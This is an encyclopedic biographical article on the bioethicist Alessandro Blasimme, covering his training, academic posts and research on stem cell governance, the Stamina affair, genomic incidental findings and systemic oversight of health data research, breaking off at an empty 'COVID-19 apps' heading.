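# Alessandro Blasimme: career in bioethics and work on health data and medical AI

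## Education, research posts and appointment at ETH Zurich

Alessandro Blasimme is an Italian-trained bioethicist who works on the ethics and governance of new biomedical technologies, including stem cell therapies, genomics, health data and medical AI. He is a senior scientist at ETH Zurich in the Health Ethics and Policy Lab, led by the bioethicist Effy Vayena. Most of the career dates given here come from his *Curriculum Vitae ac Studiorum*, signed on 11 April 2023, and outside records confirm several of them.

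Bioethics is the study of the moral and policy questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. In a hospital, a bioethicist may advise on single cases, such as whether to stop a treatment. In a university department of health sciences, the work is mostly research and teaching on more general questions, such as what patients should agree to before a hospital passes their records to researchers, or how much evidence a regulator should want before a new therapy goes on sale. Answering these questions takes both philosophical argument and facts about how laboratories, clinics and regulators behave. SNF Nostos' *Alessandro Blasimme*, a short biography for a 2026 festival in Athens, places his research at the intersection of normative bioethics (what ought to be done) and empirical study.

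### From political philosophy to the laboratory

Blasimme received his first degree, a laurea in philosophy, from La Sapienza University of Rome in 2006, with full marks and honours. His thesis was titled "Deliberative Democracy: Dealing with Moral Disagreement in the Public Space". Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning among citizens, not only from votes. Moral disagreement is a problem for this view because people can reason together in good faith and still disagree. The problem is familiar in bioethics, where a state has to settle on one rule for embryo research or genetic testing while its citizens remain divided. In 2007 he completed a master's degree in practical ethics and bioethics at the same university, under its faculties of philosophy and science.

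Blasimme then took a doctorate at the European School of Molecular Medicine in Milan. Two cancer research institutions, IFOM and the European Institute of Oncology, had set up the graduate school, which ran its doctorates with the University of Milan. The school already trained molecular oncologists and computational biologists when the philosopher Giovanni Boniolo began talks with its directors in 2004 about adding a philosophy programme. The programme opened in 2006 as "Foundations of the Life Sciences and their Ethical Consequences" (FOLSATEC). Boniolo and Campaner (2020) give a first-hand account of how it worked in *Life Sciences for Philosophers and Philosophy for Life Scientists*. The founders wanted to avoid "armchair philosophers", who discuss fictional examples or outdated science.

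The programme lasted four years. In each of the first two, students had about 250 hours of classes in subjects such as logic, epistemology, bioethics, law and statistics, and had to attend some of the biologists' classes, including genomics and developmental biology. In the first year all students, whatever their background, spent half their time in three research laboratories on the campus, learning the techniques used there. Each student then chose one laboratory, on the campus or at the oncology hospital, for half of the second year. Students spent most of the third and fourth years on their own research. Each thesis had a supervisor from the teaching staff, an outside expert on the topic, and an adviser for laboratory matters.

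Serrelli's *Concorso di dottorato presso l’ IFOM-IEO* reproduces the 2007 call for applications, which offered 17,000 euros a year and 500 hours of lectures. Boniolo and Campaner also give the figure of 500 hours. The deadline was 25 September 2007. Blasimme's first laboratory placements date from 2008, so he probably applied through this call.

His placements follow the plan closely. In 2008–2009 he was a visiting student in three groups:

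- Francesco Blasi's, which studied how cells switch genes on and off during development and in the formation of tumours;
- Simona Polo's, which worked on monoubiquitination, the attachment of a single small protein tag that alters what another protein does;
- Giuliana Pelicci's, which worked on normal and cancerous stem cells and the signals inside them.

From 2009 to 2011 Blasimme was in Giuseppe Testa's laboratory at the European Institute of Oncology. The laboratory studied histone methylation in stem cells. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and methyl groups attached to them help determine which genes a cell can use, and so whether it stays a stem cell or becomes a particular tissue. He took part in a project on cellular reprogramming, in which researchers turn one type of cell into another.

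Half a year divided among three laboratories comes to about two months of full-time work in each, which is enough to learn what an experiment involves but not to become a biologist. Blasimme stayed in Testa's group longer than the programme required, though it is unclear how much of that time he spent doing experiments. Testa's role as one of his two thesis advisers may have been more important. The other adviser was Herbert Gottweis, a professor at the University of Vienna. Blasimme wrote his dissertation, on the governance of stem cell innovation, while working in a laboratory that studied stem cells. He received his doctorate in 2012 with the grade "excellent".

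Boniolo and Campaner report that the programme had around 300 applicants and around 30 enrolments between 2006 and 2014. Twenty-four students finished, and 23 of them had a job in a university or a company when their article appeared. Students and staff published about 90 papers, and the article's examples of those in high-impact journals include one that Blasimme wrote with Maugeri in 2011. These are respectable figures for a small doctorate, but Boniolo directed it, and the article does not compare the programme's graduates with those of ordinary philosophy departments. A programme that takes one applicant in ten would probably have produced employable people anyway. In the profile *Emanuele Ratti*, Ratti, a fellow graduate who now teaches at Bristol, calls it the first graduate programme anywhere to place philosophers in biomedical laboratories systematically. Boniolo and Campaner make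 a similar claim, qualified by "as far as we know". The programme closed in 2015.

### Toulouse and Harvard

From 2012 to 2015, in his first post after the doctorate, Blasimme was a postdoctoral researcher at INSERM, the French national institute of health and medical research. He worked in a public health unit of the medical faculty at Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse, again among medical researchers rather than in a philosophy department. He also wrote for a wider public, contributing to the science news site Scienzainrete from 2009, according to *Alessandro Blasimme* (2013), a biography from Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation for which he wrote and spoke.

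During his Toulouse years, he was at Harvard from January to May 2014 on a Fulbright-Schuman fellowship, part of the US State Department's exchange scheme. *Translating innovation*, the project's entry in the Fulbright Scholar Program's official directory, gives these dates and lists the award under the academic year 2013–2014. The World Economic Forum's *Alessandro Blasimme* dates the fellowship to 2013, while his own CV gives 2014. Both dates are defensible, 2013 for the award and 2014 for the visit. The foundation's biography from November 2013 already describes him as a fellow, which fits an award made before the visit.

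The Program on Science, Technology and Society at the Harvard Kennedy School hosted Blasimme. Science and technology studies examines how scientific knowledge, law and politics shape one another. Its scholars ask, for example, why two countries with the same evidence about a technology end up with different rules for it. Blasimme's project made such a comparison, looking at the governance of stem cell therapy in the United States and Europe. He was received by Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of the field, who is also listed as a teacher in the Milan call of 2007. The Harvard visit therefore continued a line of study he had begun in his doctorate, and he may well have met Jasanoff in Milan.

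A later entry in *Past Fellows*, the list of former fellows of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes him as interested in how standards of evidence for safety and clinical benefit change when a field promises a great deal, as regenerative and personalised medicine do.

### Vayena's group and the move to ETH Zurich

Blasimme joined the Health Ethics and Policy Lab in 2015 as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich. *Effy Vayena*, a biography from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), dates the lab's founding to the same year, which makes him one of its early members.

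Vayena trained as a social historian and took a doctorate in medical history at the University of Minnesota. She was a technical officer at the World Health Organization from 2000 to 2007 and then spent eight years at the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Effy Vayena*. In 2015 she became an assistant professor of health policy at the university with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, and founded the group. She later co-chaired the World Health Organization's expert advisory group on the ethics and governance of AI in health, and in 2021 she became chair of Greece's national commission on bioethics and technology ethics.

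The lab aims to address ethical questions at the leading edge of biotechnology, including genomics and the analysis of large health datasets, according to SNF Nostos' *Effy Vayena*. ETH Zurich's advertisement for doctoral students, *Doctoral Student in the Health Ethics and Policy lab*, lists its members' fields as philosophy, social science, medicine, public health, data science and law, and mentions both theoretical and empirical methods. Blasimme had previously worked mainly on stem cells and regenerative medicine, so joining the lab moved him towards work on data. By December 2016 Vayena was hosting a conference on digital health at the University of Zurich. It sold out quickly and included sessions on the ownership of health data, privacy and trust, according to University of Zurich's *Health Ethics and Policy Lab hosts successful event on Digital Health*.

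On 17 May 2017 the ETH Board, which governs the federal institutes of technology, appointed Vayena full professor of bioethics at ETH Zurich. The Board's *18 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017) cites the importance of health ethics, particularly for the future training of medical students, and a link to big data, one of the university's strategic priorities. The lab followed her that year from an institute of epidemiology and biostatistics at the University of Zurich to ETH's Department of Health Sciences and Technology.

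Blasimme's post there, as "Senior Researcher II", also began in 2017. He had already worked in Vayena's group for about two years and stayed in it when it moved, though some short biographies describe this only as joining ETH Zurich.

In 2019 Blasimme became a permanent senior scientist in the ethics and epistemology of medicine. Epistemology is the study of knowledge, which in medicine includes what counts as good evidence that a treatment works. A senior scientist is not a professor, but leads a field of teaching, a field of research or a research group under ETH Zurich's 2014 ordinance on academic staff, the *Verordnung über das wissenschaftliche Personal der Eidgenössischen Technischen Hochschule Zürich*. Most fixed-term research staff have to leave after six years, or nine if they work on teaching and research projects. Only the university's executive board can make a fixed-term contract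 permanent, and only at the request of the head of the department. The ordinance has two grades of senior scientist, and the higher one requires the title of adjunct professor at ETH. Blasimme's CV doesn't list that title, so he more likely holds the lower grade.

### Teaching

Blasimme lectures in bioethics at ETH Zurich. He took two courses there on university teaching, in November 2018 and February 2019. Between the two, he took a course on the regulation of medical technology, which is relevant to his writing on how new devices and software reach patients.

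Much of his other teaching is in joint programmes with other universities. Since 2019 he has been on the faculty of the Stavros Niarchos Foundation Bioethics Academy, which Vayena's chair at ETH runs with the Berman Institute of Bioethics at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. The foundation, a Greek philanthropic organisation, funds the academy and says the academy's purpose is to "expand awareness of bioethics in Greece". The academy opened with an intensive summer course in Athens, which Vayena directed with Jeffrey Kahn, the head of the Berman Institute.

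He also helped to create a doctoral school on the ethics of science and technology for the IDEA League, an alliance of five European technical universities: ETH Zurich, TU Delft, RWTH Aachen, Chalmers in Gothenburg and Politecnico di Milano. The idea came from staff rather than the universities' leaders. They formed a working group on ethics in November 2017, which made the school a priority at its first meeting in person, in Milan a year later. IDEA League's *Ethics of Science and Technology* (2021), the course page for the 2021 edition, lists Blasimme as a member of the scientific board and reports that the course filled up and had a waiting list. That edition had three modules of four days each, between April and June. The organisers put the first two online because of the pandemic and hoped to hold part of the third at Politecnico di Milano's campus in Lecco. Ethicists taught doctoral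 students from technical universities, including engineers, scientists and people with an interest in ethics.

Since 2022 Blasimme has been a visiting professor at La Sapienza, where he earned his first two degrees. He also holds the Italian national qualification that makes scholars eligible for associate professorships at Italian universities, in two fields: logic and philosophy of science, and general and clinical pathology. The second field is surprising for a philosophy graduate and suggests that the assessors gave weight to his biomedical work.

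### Current position

In 2026 Blasimme was still in Vayena's group. His biography for SNF Nostos, the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's summer festival in Athens, lists him as "Senior Scientist and Lecturer in Bioethics", although the line under his name gives his older title of senior researcher. Vayena still directed the lab and, according to *Effy Vayena*, her SNF Nostos biography, was to become ETH Zurich's vice president for knowledge transfer and corporate relations that year. Syndicate's online profile, *Alessandro Blasimme*, lists a doctorate from Geneva and an associate professorship in Turin, but it is unreliable because it contradicts his CV and the institutional biographies.

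Blasimme went to the festival as a contributor to an ETH exhibition, which ran from 21 to 28 June 2026 in the lobby of the Greek National Opera. He was responsible for ensuring that its ethical content was sound. SNF Nostos' *Artefacts of the future, ethical echoes in medicine* describes objects that artists 3D printed and carved by hand in the form of archaeological finds from an imagined technological future. According to SNF Nostos' earlier page on the exhibition, one was an amphora containing an artificial womb, accompanied by the question of how such a device might change autonomy and responsibility in reproduction. Visitors scanned a code to discuss each object with a language model, which then drew a visual "fingerprint" of the conversation.

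## Early work on stem cells, genomics and science policy

Before he joined Vayena's group, Blasimme wrote mainly about stem cells and who should decide when a new treatment is ready for patients. Stem cells can renew themselves and turn into more specialised cells. Researchers in regenerative medicine try to use them, along with gene therapy and engineered tissue, to repair damaged organs. Around 2010 the field had few proven treatments, and private clinics in several countries were already selling unproven ones.

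### The dissertation on stem cell governance

In *Regenerative Medicine and the Governance of Stem Cell Innovation*, Blasimme (2011) asked how a democracy can steer medical innovation, support science and still leave room for citizens who disagree. He described two camps that each accused the other of putting profit first. Companies, patent holders and regulators treated stem cells as drugs, standard products that a firm makes, tests in controlled clinical trials and sells. Doctors at private clinics saw the cells as natural products that were safe enough to give to patients directly, and they earned their money from the procedure, as surgeons do.

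Blasimme objected mostly to the way the two sides fought. Regulators and established scientists used rules to shut their opponents out, a tactic he calls "framing-out", and the clinics replied by attacking the regulators' motives. In his view, a state may reject a type of treatment, but it owes the public reasons that do not depend on who has more power. He applied this even to approaches he found scientifically and ethically unattractive. He also did not consider the state neutral, since governments also pursue national advantage in biotechnology.

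His proposals came from technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects before it spreads, often on behalf of a parliament. This practice faces a dilemma that the social scientist David Collingridge described in 1980: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and later it is too entrenched to change. One of Blasimme's suggestions was the citizens' jury, in which twelve to twenty-five people meet for two to four days to study and discuss a question. He also wanted some stem cell trials to give patient groups and non-governmental organisations a say in how the treatment develops.

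These ideas are sensible but mostly procedural, as he admits. They leave open what should happen if people hear the evidence and still want a treatment that no evidence supports. Blasimme relied on the hope, taken from political theorists, that having to give reasons in public tends to eliminate preferences based on false beliefs.

His two advisers came from different fields, and the dissertation draws on both. Testa ran a stem cell laboratory and was deputy director of a research unit on biomedical humanities. Blasimme spent almost three quarters of his doctorate doing laboratory work, and wrote that without this experience his ideas on how scientists establish facts "would have looked quite different". Testa also took part in REMEDiE (2011), a project that compared the economics, politics and ethics of regenerative medicine in Europe and elsewhere. Blasimme presented some of his material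 at its closing conference in Bilbao.

Gottweis, a political scientist, had written a book on the politics of genetic engineering in Europe and the United States. He argued that the stories people tell about a technology help settle where science ends and politics begins. Blasimme applies this idea in his account of the two camps. A drug agency has power over cells only if they count as a drug rather than as part of a medical procedure.

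### The p53 gene and the limits of mechanisms

Blasimme also wrote on the philosophy of biology. *What mechanisms can't do* (2013), written with Maugeri and Germain, criticized the "new mechanistic philosophy", then a leading account of explanation in the life sciences. On this view, biologists explain something by describing its mechanism, the set of parts and activities that regularly produces it, and they make progress by filling in the missing steps. For example, they explain how a cell makes a protein by describing how it copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and builds the protein from the copy.

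The three authors reply that an organism contains far too many causes for anyone to describe them all, so researchers need some way to choose among them. Their example is pool, where the cue gives the ball its speed and also leaves a little chalk on it. The chalk has a tiny effect on the ball's path, but players ignore it because they only care whether the ball drops. Unlike pool players, biologists seldom know in advance how much each factor matters. They rely on "explanatory frameworks", loose collections of ideas, standards of evidence and laboratory techniques, to decide which causes deserve study.

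Their evidence is the history of p53, one of the most studied genes in cancer research. In the 1970s researchers found large amounts of its protein in cells infected with a tumour virus. Most of them then saw cancer as a failure of gene regulation, usually caused by a virus, and assumed the protein was a by-product. By the early 1980s many had come to see cancer as a disease of mutated genes. They could also now test pairs of genes by inserting them into rat cells to see whether the cells became cancerous. In 1984 this test showed that p53 and *ras*, a known cancer gene, made the cells cancerous together but not alone. The share of cancer papers about p53 rose almost fivefold.

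The result was misleading. In 1988 two groups failed to repeat it with other copies of the gene. The earlier copies turned out to have carried a mutation, whereas normal p53 protects against cancer.

Later, some researchers came to think that certain tumours grow from a small number of stem-like cells, which gave them a reason to study p53 in stem cells. In 2009 the groups of Pier Giuseppe Pelicci and Pier Paolo di Fiore, who later examined Blasimme's dissertation, reported that the gene also affects how breast stem cells divide. Without it, most divisions are symmetric and the stem cells multiply. The earlier findings about p53 still stood, and the authors use this to distinguish their frameworks from Thomas Kuhn's paradigms, which replace one another.

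The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The authors accept that biological explanations usually take the form of mechanisms, and deny only that mechanisms are enough. This is convincing, since a half-finished diagram of p53's activity would not have led anyone to look at stem cells. Their idea of a framework is less convincing because it covers so much, from hunches to laboratory equipment, that it is hard to say what would count against it. The rise in publications may owe as much to one striking experiment as to a change of outlook, and failed replications, an ordinary part of science, corrected the 1984 result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "explanatory frameworks" next to theories, models and paradigms as possible ways to describe cancer research, and reports no agreement among philosophers.

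### The policy "valley of death"

In Toulouse, Blasimme joined the research group of Anne Cambon-Thomsen, a doctor and specialist in human immunogenetics who had sat on the French national bioethics committee. He wrote his main paper of this period with her and Eric Meslin, who directed the bioethics centre at Indiana University. Meslin had run President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised on embryonic stem cells after scientists first isolated them in 1998. Meslin declared in the paper that he was a consultant to the drug company Eli Lilly.

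Medical researchers use "valley of death" for the gap in which promising laboratory findings get lost before they become treatments. In *Mapping the translational science policy 'valley of death'*, Meslin, Blasimme and Cambon-Thomsen (2013) argue that policy has a similar gap, because governments have to turn broad hopes about what science will do for society into budgets, laws, regulations and guidance. They mention obstacles such as ambiguous rules, needless bureaucracy, weak commercial incentives and too few chances to revise a law when knowledge changes.

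Their first example is embryonic stem cell research. France banned research on embryos in 1994, allowed exceptions in 2004, revised the conditions in 2011 and was considering conditional authorisation in 2013. The United States went through years of advice and rule-making without settling on a federal policy. Scientists reported that the uncertainty had harmed their work. The authors believed that by 2013 the moral status of the embryo was no longer the main obstacle to stem cell science, and that policy might have taken its place.

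### The Stamina affair

Their second example, still unfolding as they wrote, was the Stamina Foundation in Italy. Set up in 2009, the foundation claimed that it could turn stem cells from bone marrow into nerve cells and use them to treat neurological diseases, but it had published no data showing that the method was safe or effective. A hospital in Brescia, the Spedali Civili, nevertheless gave the injections as "compassionate use", which lets doctors offer an unapproved treatment, outside a trial, to seriously ill patients who have no good alternative.

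In 2012 the Italian drug agency, AIFA, inspected the hospital and banned the procedure there. That August a judge overrode the agency and authorised injections for a two-year-old girl with spinal muscular atrophy, an incurable muscle-wasting disease. Other families won similar court orders. Italian law allowed compassionate use of cell therapies only if there was published scientific evidence and a local ethics committee had judged the risks and benefits favourably. According to Meslin and colleagues, the judges overlooked both conditions.

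Public support for the families grew, and in 2013 the health ministry issued a special decree, which parliament amended and approved. The decree set aside three million euros for a clinical trial. Meslin and colleagues also write that it made the treatment freely available to patients with rare diseases for eighteen months, but Solarino, Laforgia and colleagues (2015) write in *Stem cell therapy* that the law only let existing treatments continue. Solarino and colleagues are probably right, because an Italian court later relied on the same decree to refuse a patient access to the treatment.

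Two expert committees appointed by the health minister found Stamina's method unfit even for a trial, and in November 2014 the ministry declared that the experiment could not go on. The Constitutional Court held that decisions about treatments must rest on scientific knowledge, not on the political discretion of legislators. The European Court of Human Rights found that refusing access to the therapy violated no human right. Stamina's founder accepted a plea bargain in 2015. Zettler (2015), in *Compassionate use of experimental therapies*, reports that by then more than 100 patients had received the treatment and many had paid thousands of euros. She takes these figures from a 2014 article by Blasimme and Emmanuelle Rial-Sebbag on the European court's ruling.

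Stamina is an odd illustration of a valley of death, which refers to good ideas that never reach patients, because it was a bad idea that reached them too easily. The case does show that a country can have adequate rules and still fail to apply them.

### Four remedies

Meslin and colleagues suggest four ways to improve matters:

- **A new social contract for science.** After 1945, governments gave scientists money and freedom in return for useful knowledge. The authors think this bargain no longer works, and want more occasions for the public to discuss where research is going and what assumptions lie behind it.
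- **Better evidence about policy.** Researchers should study what different rules actually do. One of the authors' examples is ELSI 2.0, an international collaboration on the ethics of genomics in which two of them took part.
- **Different reasons for funding.** Governments should support science for its own value and its place in society, and rely less on promises of jobs and national advantage.
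- **Common goals.** Countries and social groups should look for shared aims, build trust and coordinate their rules across borders.

The call for more public involvement is in tension with the Stamina case, in which public pressure helped to override the evidence. The authors acknowledge this, writing that public expectations must help to shape research but that "we must be wary of potentially unreasonable demands". They propose involving the public early, before a dispute becomes entrenched, and basing the discussion on solid evidence. They concede that Stamina raises doubts about whether such different views of regenerative medicine can ever be reconciled, and conclude that scientists need to work more closely with the social sciences and humanities.

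This answer is fair but incomplete. A citizens' jury with time and good information is very different from a campaign on behalf of sick children. But an early public discussion of stem cells would have done little for a parent in 2012 whose child was dying, and it leaves open who should have the final say when public demand and evidence conflict. The affair also challenges Blasimme's earlier hope that public reasoning weeds out false beliefs, since AIFA had given its reasons and they did not prevail.

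The other remedies would not have helped much either. Research on policy is useful, but Italy already had a sound rule and an agency that applied it. Better reasons for funding might have counted against the three million euros, but the proposal includes no means of resisting political pressure. It would also be demanding for scientists. In the proposal's own example, Louis Pasteur sought money for his fermentation research in 1864 by pointing to the French wine trade. The families and the scientists presumably already had a common goal, the children's recovery, and disagreed about whether the injections would achieve it.

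Zettler's explanation is more practical. She finds little wrong with Italy's formal policy and blames the outcome on who made the decisions. Judges and politicians find it hard to refuse a sympathetic patient, so she would leave such requests to expert agencies with specific criteria. Her past work as a lawyer at the US Food and Drug Administration may incline her towards agencies, though she acknowledges that they feel public pressure too. Still, her proposal addresses the point at which the Italian system failed. Meslin and colleagues call for trusted authorities in general terms but do not explain how to protect one that has already made the right decision.

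### Genomics in Toulouse

Alongside his work on stem cells, which had a grant from the Midi-Pyrénées region, Blasimme was the bioethicist on two EU-funded genomics projects. CAGEKID (Cancer Genomics of the Kidney) studied the genetics of kidney cancer. ESGI (the European Sequencing and Genotyping Infrastructure) was a network for reading and comparing DNA.

Large sequencing studies raise, more often than older studies did, the ethical question of whether researchers should tell participants about incidental findings. Bioethicists use this term for findings that lie outside the aims of a study but may matter to a participant's health or to a decision about having children. For example, a researcher who reads the whole genome of a person with kidney cancer may find a variant that raises the risk of a different disease.

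Those in favour of reporting results to participants argue that participants have contributed to science and deserve something in return, and that the information may help them protect their health or plan their lives. But checking and reporting results can put an excessive burden on researchers, and the news may cause anxiety, as *Ethical and legal implications of whole genome and whole exome sequencing* sets out. Researchers may also owe participants less than a doctor would.

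Blasimme contributed to this debate while he was in Toulouse. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' publications, lists two three-page pieces in the *American Journal of Bioethics*: "Disclosing Results to Genomic Research Participants: Differences That Matter" (2012) and "Genomic Incidental Findings: Reducing the Burden to Be Fair" (2013).

National rules on disclosing genetic findings have differed widely. Japan's 2008 guidelines required researchers to disclose genetic information to participants who asked for it, unless it was likely to harm them, while Singapore's 2015 guidelines advised researchers to return clinically significant results, according to *Return of individual genomic research results*. In the United States, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended in 2022 that patients be told of incidental findings in 78 genes linked to conditions that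 doctors can act on. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* points out that this advice is voluntary and meant for clinicians, so it does not determine researchers' obligations to participants.

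## Health data, digital health and the proposal for systemic oversight

Precision medicine fits care to a patient's genes, environment and lifestyle, so it needs far more data than DNA alone. To learn why a drug helps one patient and harms another, researchers have to compare large numbers of people and track their lifestyles and health over the years. In January 2015 President Obama launched the Precision Medicine Initiative, built around a cohort of at least one million volunteers whom researchers would follow over time. Blasimme joined Vayena's group the same year.

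### Research participants as partners

The initiative's leaders promised to treat volunteers as active partners in research. Blasimme and Vayena (2016), in *Becoming partners, retaining autonomy*, welcomed the idea but cautioned that bioethicists had developed it largely for biobanks. Biobanks store tissue and DNA, often from people who already have something in common, such as a rare disease. Such a group can discuss a study and negotiate its terms, but a million strangers who sign up individually cannot do so, at least at first, because they don't yet form a community.

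Blasimme and Vayena base their solution on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. In medical ethics, respecting autonomy usually means making sure a patient understands a choice and makes it without pressure. Raz was concerned with whole lives, and held that an autonomous person also needs an adequate range of worthwhile options. Trivial options don't count, so letting trial participants choose the colour of their pills would not make them more autonomous. Blasimme and Vayena argue that a say in running the cohort is a worthwhile option, so respecting participants requires offering it. They propose that volunteers be told about this option when they enrol, and that they be able to take part, directly or through representatives, in bodies that decide how researchers collect, use and share the data. Volunteers should also set much of the agenda, in their view.

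This explains why such an option is good to have, but not why anyone is owed it. Raz asks for an adequate range of options, which most people could have without a seat on a research committee. Nearly everyone in a cohort of a million would also have to rely on representatives, and the few who volunteered for committee work might be quite unlike the rest.

The two authors also warned that institutions might use participation merely to win public approval. Their other 2016 paper listed by PhilPeople, "'Tailored-to-You': Public Engagement and the Political Legitimation of Precision Medicine", covers this political use of participation. A government that wants a million people's data needs them to see the project as legitimate, and inviting them to take part is one way to achieve that. "Becoming partners" says the sign of a sincere invitation is that participants get some control over what is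 discussed. The authors accept that this can be inconvenient for scientists. Platforms such as PatientsLikeMe let patients direct their own part in research, but can also help them break a trial's rules.

### Why consent and privacy law fall short

In *Health Research with Big Data*, Vayena and Blasimme (2018) turn to the institutions that supervise research. They describe health data as an "ecosystem" of data sources, technical capabilities and interested parties. The sources now include loyalty cards, pollution records and social media as well as hospital files, and some researchers have searched Twitter for signs of drug side effects. The parties include technology companies with little background in research ethics. Vayena declared that she chaired the ethics advisory board of a Swiss government programme to widen access to health data, and that she favoured both greater access and better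 governance.

Informed consent requires researchers to tell participants about a study's purpose, risks and procedures before they agree. Researchers who keep data for decades can't describe uses that nobody has thought of yet, so many ask for broad consent, a general agreement to future research. In the United States and Europe, they can generally reuse stored data without asking again once they have removed the identifying details. Data from phones and apps usually come with no research consent, only a privacy notice that few people read. Consent to two separate collections of data is unlikely to cover everything researchers could learn by linking them. Vayena and Blasimme worry that consent forms give people an illusion of control when they can't properly inform them.

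Some newer forms of consent let participants choose which types of study to support, or update their preferences online. The authors want more of these options, but point out that they make participants responsible for protecting themselves. Some will share so little that research suffers, and others so much that insurers or employers can use the data against them. Individual consent also works poorly for data that reveal something about other people, as a genetic test does about relatives.

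The authors consider new privacy laws necessary but insufficient. Such laws commonly limit the use of data to a purpose stated in advance, which is difficult when researchers invent new analyses as they go. Differences between national laws hinder international projects. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, created a new role, the data protection officer, whose work then had to be coordinated with that of ethics committees and other bodies.

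Some projects never reach an ethics committee. *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca et al., 2021), which Blasimme and Vayena co-wrote, discusses the 2014 "emotional contagion" study, in which Facebook altered what users saw to find out whether their moods would change. US law did not require an ethics review because the data counted as non-identifiable, the researchers had no direct contact with users, and the team included employees of a private company.

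There is a strong case against relying on consent, but a weaker one against relying on law. The Facebook study went unreviewed because of how the rules were written, and legislators could rewrite them.

### The six features

Vayena and Blasimme call their answer systemic oversight. It consists of six features that they want all bodies supervising health data research to share. The features come in three pairs, each responding to a difficulty with this kind of research. In a hypothetical case, a company's fitness app records heart rate, sleep and running routes to give training advice. A university obtains the data of 200,000 users and links them to hospital records to predict who will develop heart disease.

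One difficulty is predicting which data and methods researchers will use next. *Adaptivity* is the ability to create suitable oversight for new kinds of data. An ethics committee used to hospital records may have no procedure for running routes, which show where people live. It would have to develop one, perhaps requiring researchers to delete the start and end of each run. *Flexibility* means treating data according to their use and not just their source. A step count from a training diary deserves the same care as a medical record once researchers use it to help predict a heart attack.

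Another difficulty is that researchers can reuse data for many years. *Monitoring* means that oversight continues after a committee has approved a study. If the researchers add shopping data in the third year, someone should check whether anyone can now identify individual users, or whether insurers have started asking for the predictions. *Responsiveness* means having measures ready to keep such risks from turning into harm, and to limit any harm that occurs. After a leak, the university would cut off access, warn the users and compensate those who suffered a loss.

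The remaining two principles deal with what data about some people reveal about others. *Reflexivity* means critically examining the categories and assumptions behind the research. People who use fitness apps may be younger and richer than most heart patients, and a prediction that marks a district as high-risk affects residents who have never used the app. *Inclusiveness* means involving the people affected early on, including groups that researchers often overlook. App users, heart patients and residents of that district would discuss the study while its design could still change.

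These aims are reasonable, but they can conflict, and the authors do not rank them. For instance, the university must keep a way of contacting users to warn them about a new risk, which makes the data less anonymous.

### Who would do the overseeing

The 2018 paper does not assign the work to any particular body and leaves procedures for later. In *Systemic Oversight*, a blog post about the proposal, Blasimme and Vayena ask funders, universities and scientific societies to write guidelines, and expect that new assessment tools and committees will be needed. In the fitness example, the university's ethics committee could review the study and a funder could attach conditions to its grant. Neither would have much control over the app company, which could offer the same data to another buyer unless privacy law prevented it.

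The proposal also gives the overseers no new powers. The authors write in the post that the six features need not become binding. Yet they hope for benefits like those that followed the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on human participants. By their own account, those benefits came when the report was turned into regulatory standards, so researchers knew in advance what they had to do.

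In *Towards Adaptive Governance in Big Data Health Research*, Blasimme and Vayena (2021) addressed implementation by borrowing from principles-based regulation, in which a regulator sets broad aims and firms decide how to meet them. Britain's Financial Services Authority had used this approach for banks and other financial firms. The precedent is discouraging because the approach lost much of its credibility in the 2008 financial crisis, and the government later abolished the authority. Health data research also lacks a single regulator with the power to punish, which the authority had.

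The authors acknowledge that there is no straightforward answer to why anyone would adopt the principles without a central regulator. They rely on good faith, a shared interest in public trust, and organisations learning from one another. They suggest, among other things, publishing procedures, making committees more representative and scheduling regular policy revisions, as France does with its national consultations on bioethics law. They also report that they were presenting the framework to regulators and research organisations.

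They say less about how to tell whether the framework works. The chapter mentions their study of biobanks, where they found that existing governance did not match the six features. The study measures adherence to the framework without testing whether it protects anyone. A better test would compare institutions that adopt the framework with similar ones that don't, measuring privacy breaches, the time taken to deal with them, participant complaints and research delays.

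Workload is another problem. Ferretti and colleagues report that ethics committees already have too many studies to review, that members often work unpaid, and that different committees judge similar projects differently. Monitoring every data project for years would add greatly to their workload. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* proposes a more concrete plan, in which review boards would have to oversee big data research even when it uses no identifiable data, and could audit each phase from planning to publication. The boards would presumably need more staff to do this.

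### Use in Canada and other responses

The most detailed outside use of the framework is a study of Canadian health organisations that worked with technology start-ups during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Governing partnerships with technology companies as part of the COVID-19 response*, Harish, Samson and colleagues (2022) examined three partnerships, one for remote consultations with people in long-term care homes, one for a secure messaging system for hospital doctors, and one for data analysis for a public health organisation. They collected 210 documents and interviewed 26 people, using the framework's six features to help plan the interviews and sort the answers.

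The researchers found examples of every feature. The start-up behind the remote consultations kept a risk register, which the researchers classed as monitoring. The public health organisation consulted privacy, legal and ethics experts before using new data sources, an example of inclusiveness. Under time pressure, the partners shortened procurement and replaced some formal documents with quick meetings, but they still consulted the people affected and watched for new risks. Hospitals also saved time by asking one another what had worked.

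Some findings fit the framework less well. Burnout and staff turnover affected all three partnerships, but the framework does not cover them. Participants did not prioritize publishing details of the partnerships, whereas Blasimme and Vayena want governance to be visible. The researchers also combined adaptivity and flexibility into one category, which suggests that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

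The study shows that the framework is useful for describing how people govern a project, but not that it improves governance. The people interviewed had not explicitly used it and may not have known about it, so their success can't be credited to it. The researchers acknowledge that all three partnerships had succeeded. Without failures for comparison, it is impossible to say whether the six features made a difference or are simply what competent managers do anyway.

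Systemic oversight seems to have attracted little direct criticism, and the closest thing to a critical response is its authors' own discussion of enforcement in the 2021 chapter. Other writers have approached the same problem differently. *Biobanks as fiduciaries of biosamples and data* proposes treating biobanks as fiduciaries, which, like trustees, are legally required to act loyally for those who depend on them. Donors' ability to enforce these duties would vary from country to country, but the proposal would make each biobank answerable to its donors. According to *When genomics companies act as biobanks*, companies that hold large genetic collections still fall outside the established rules for biobanks, a gap that worried Vayena and Blasimme in 2018.

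### COVID-19 apps

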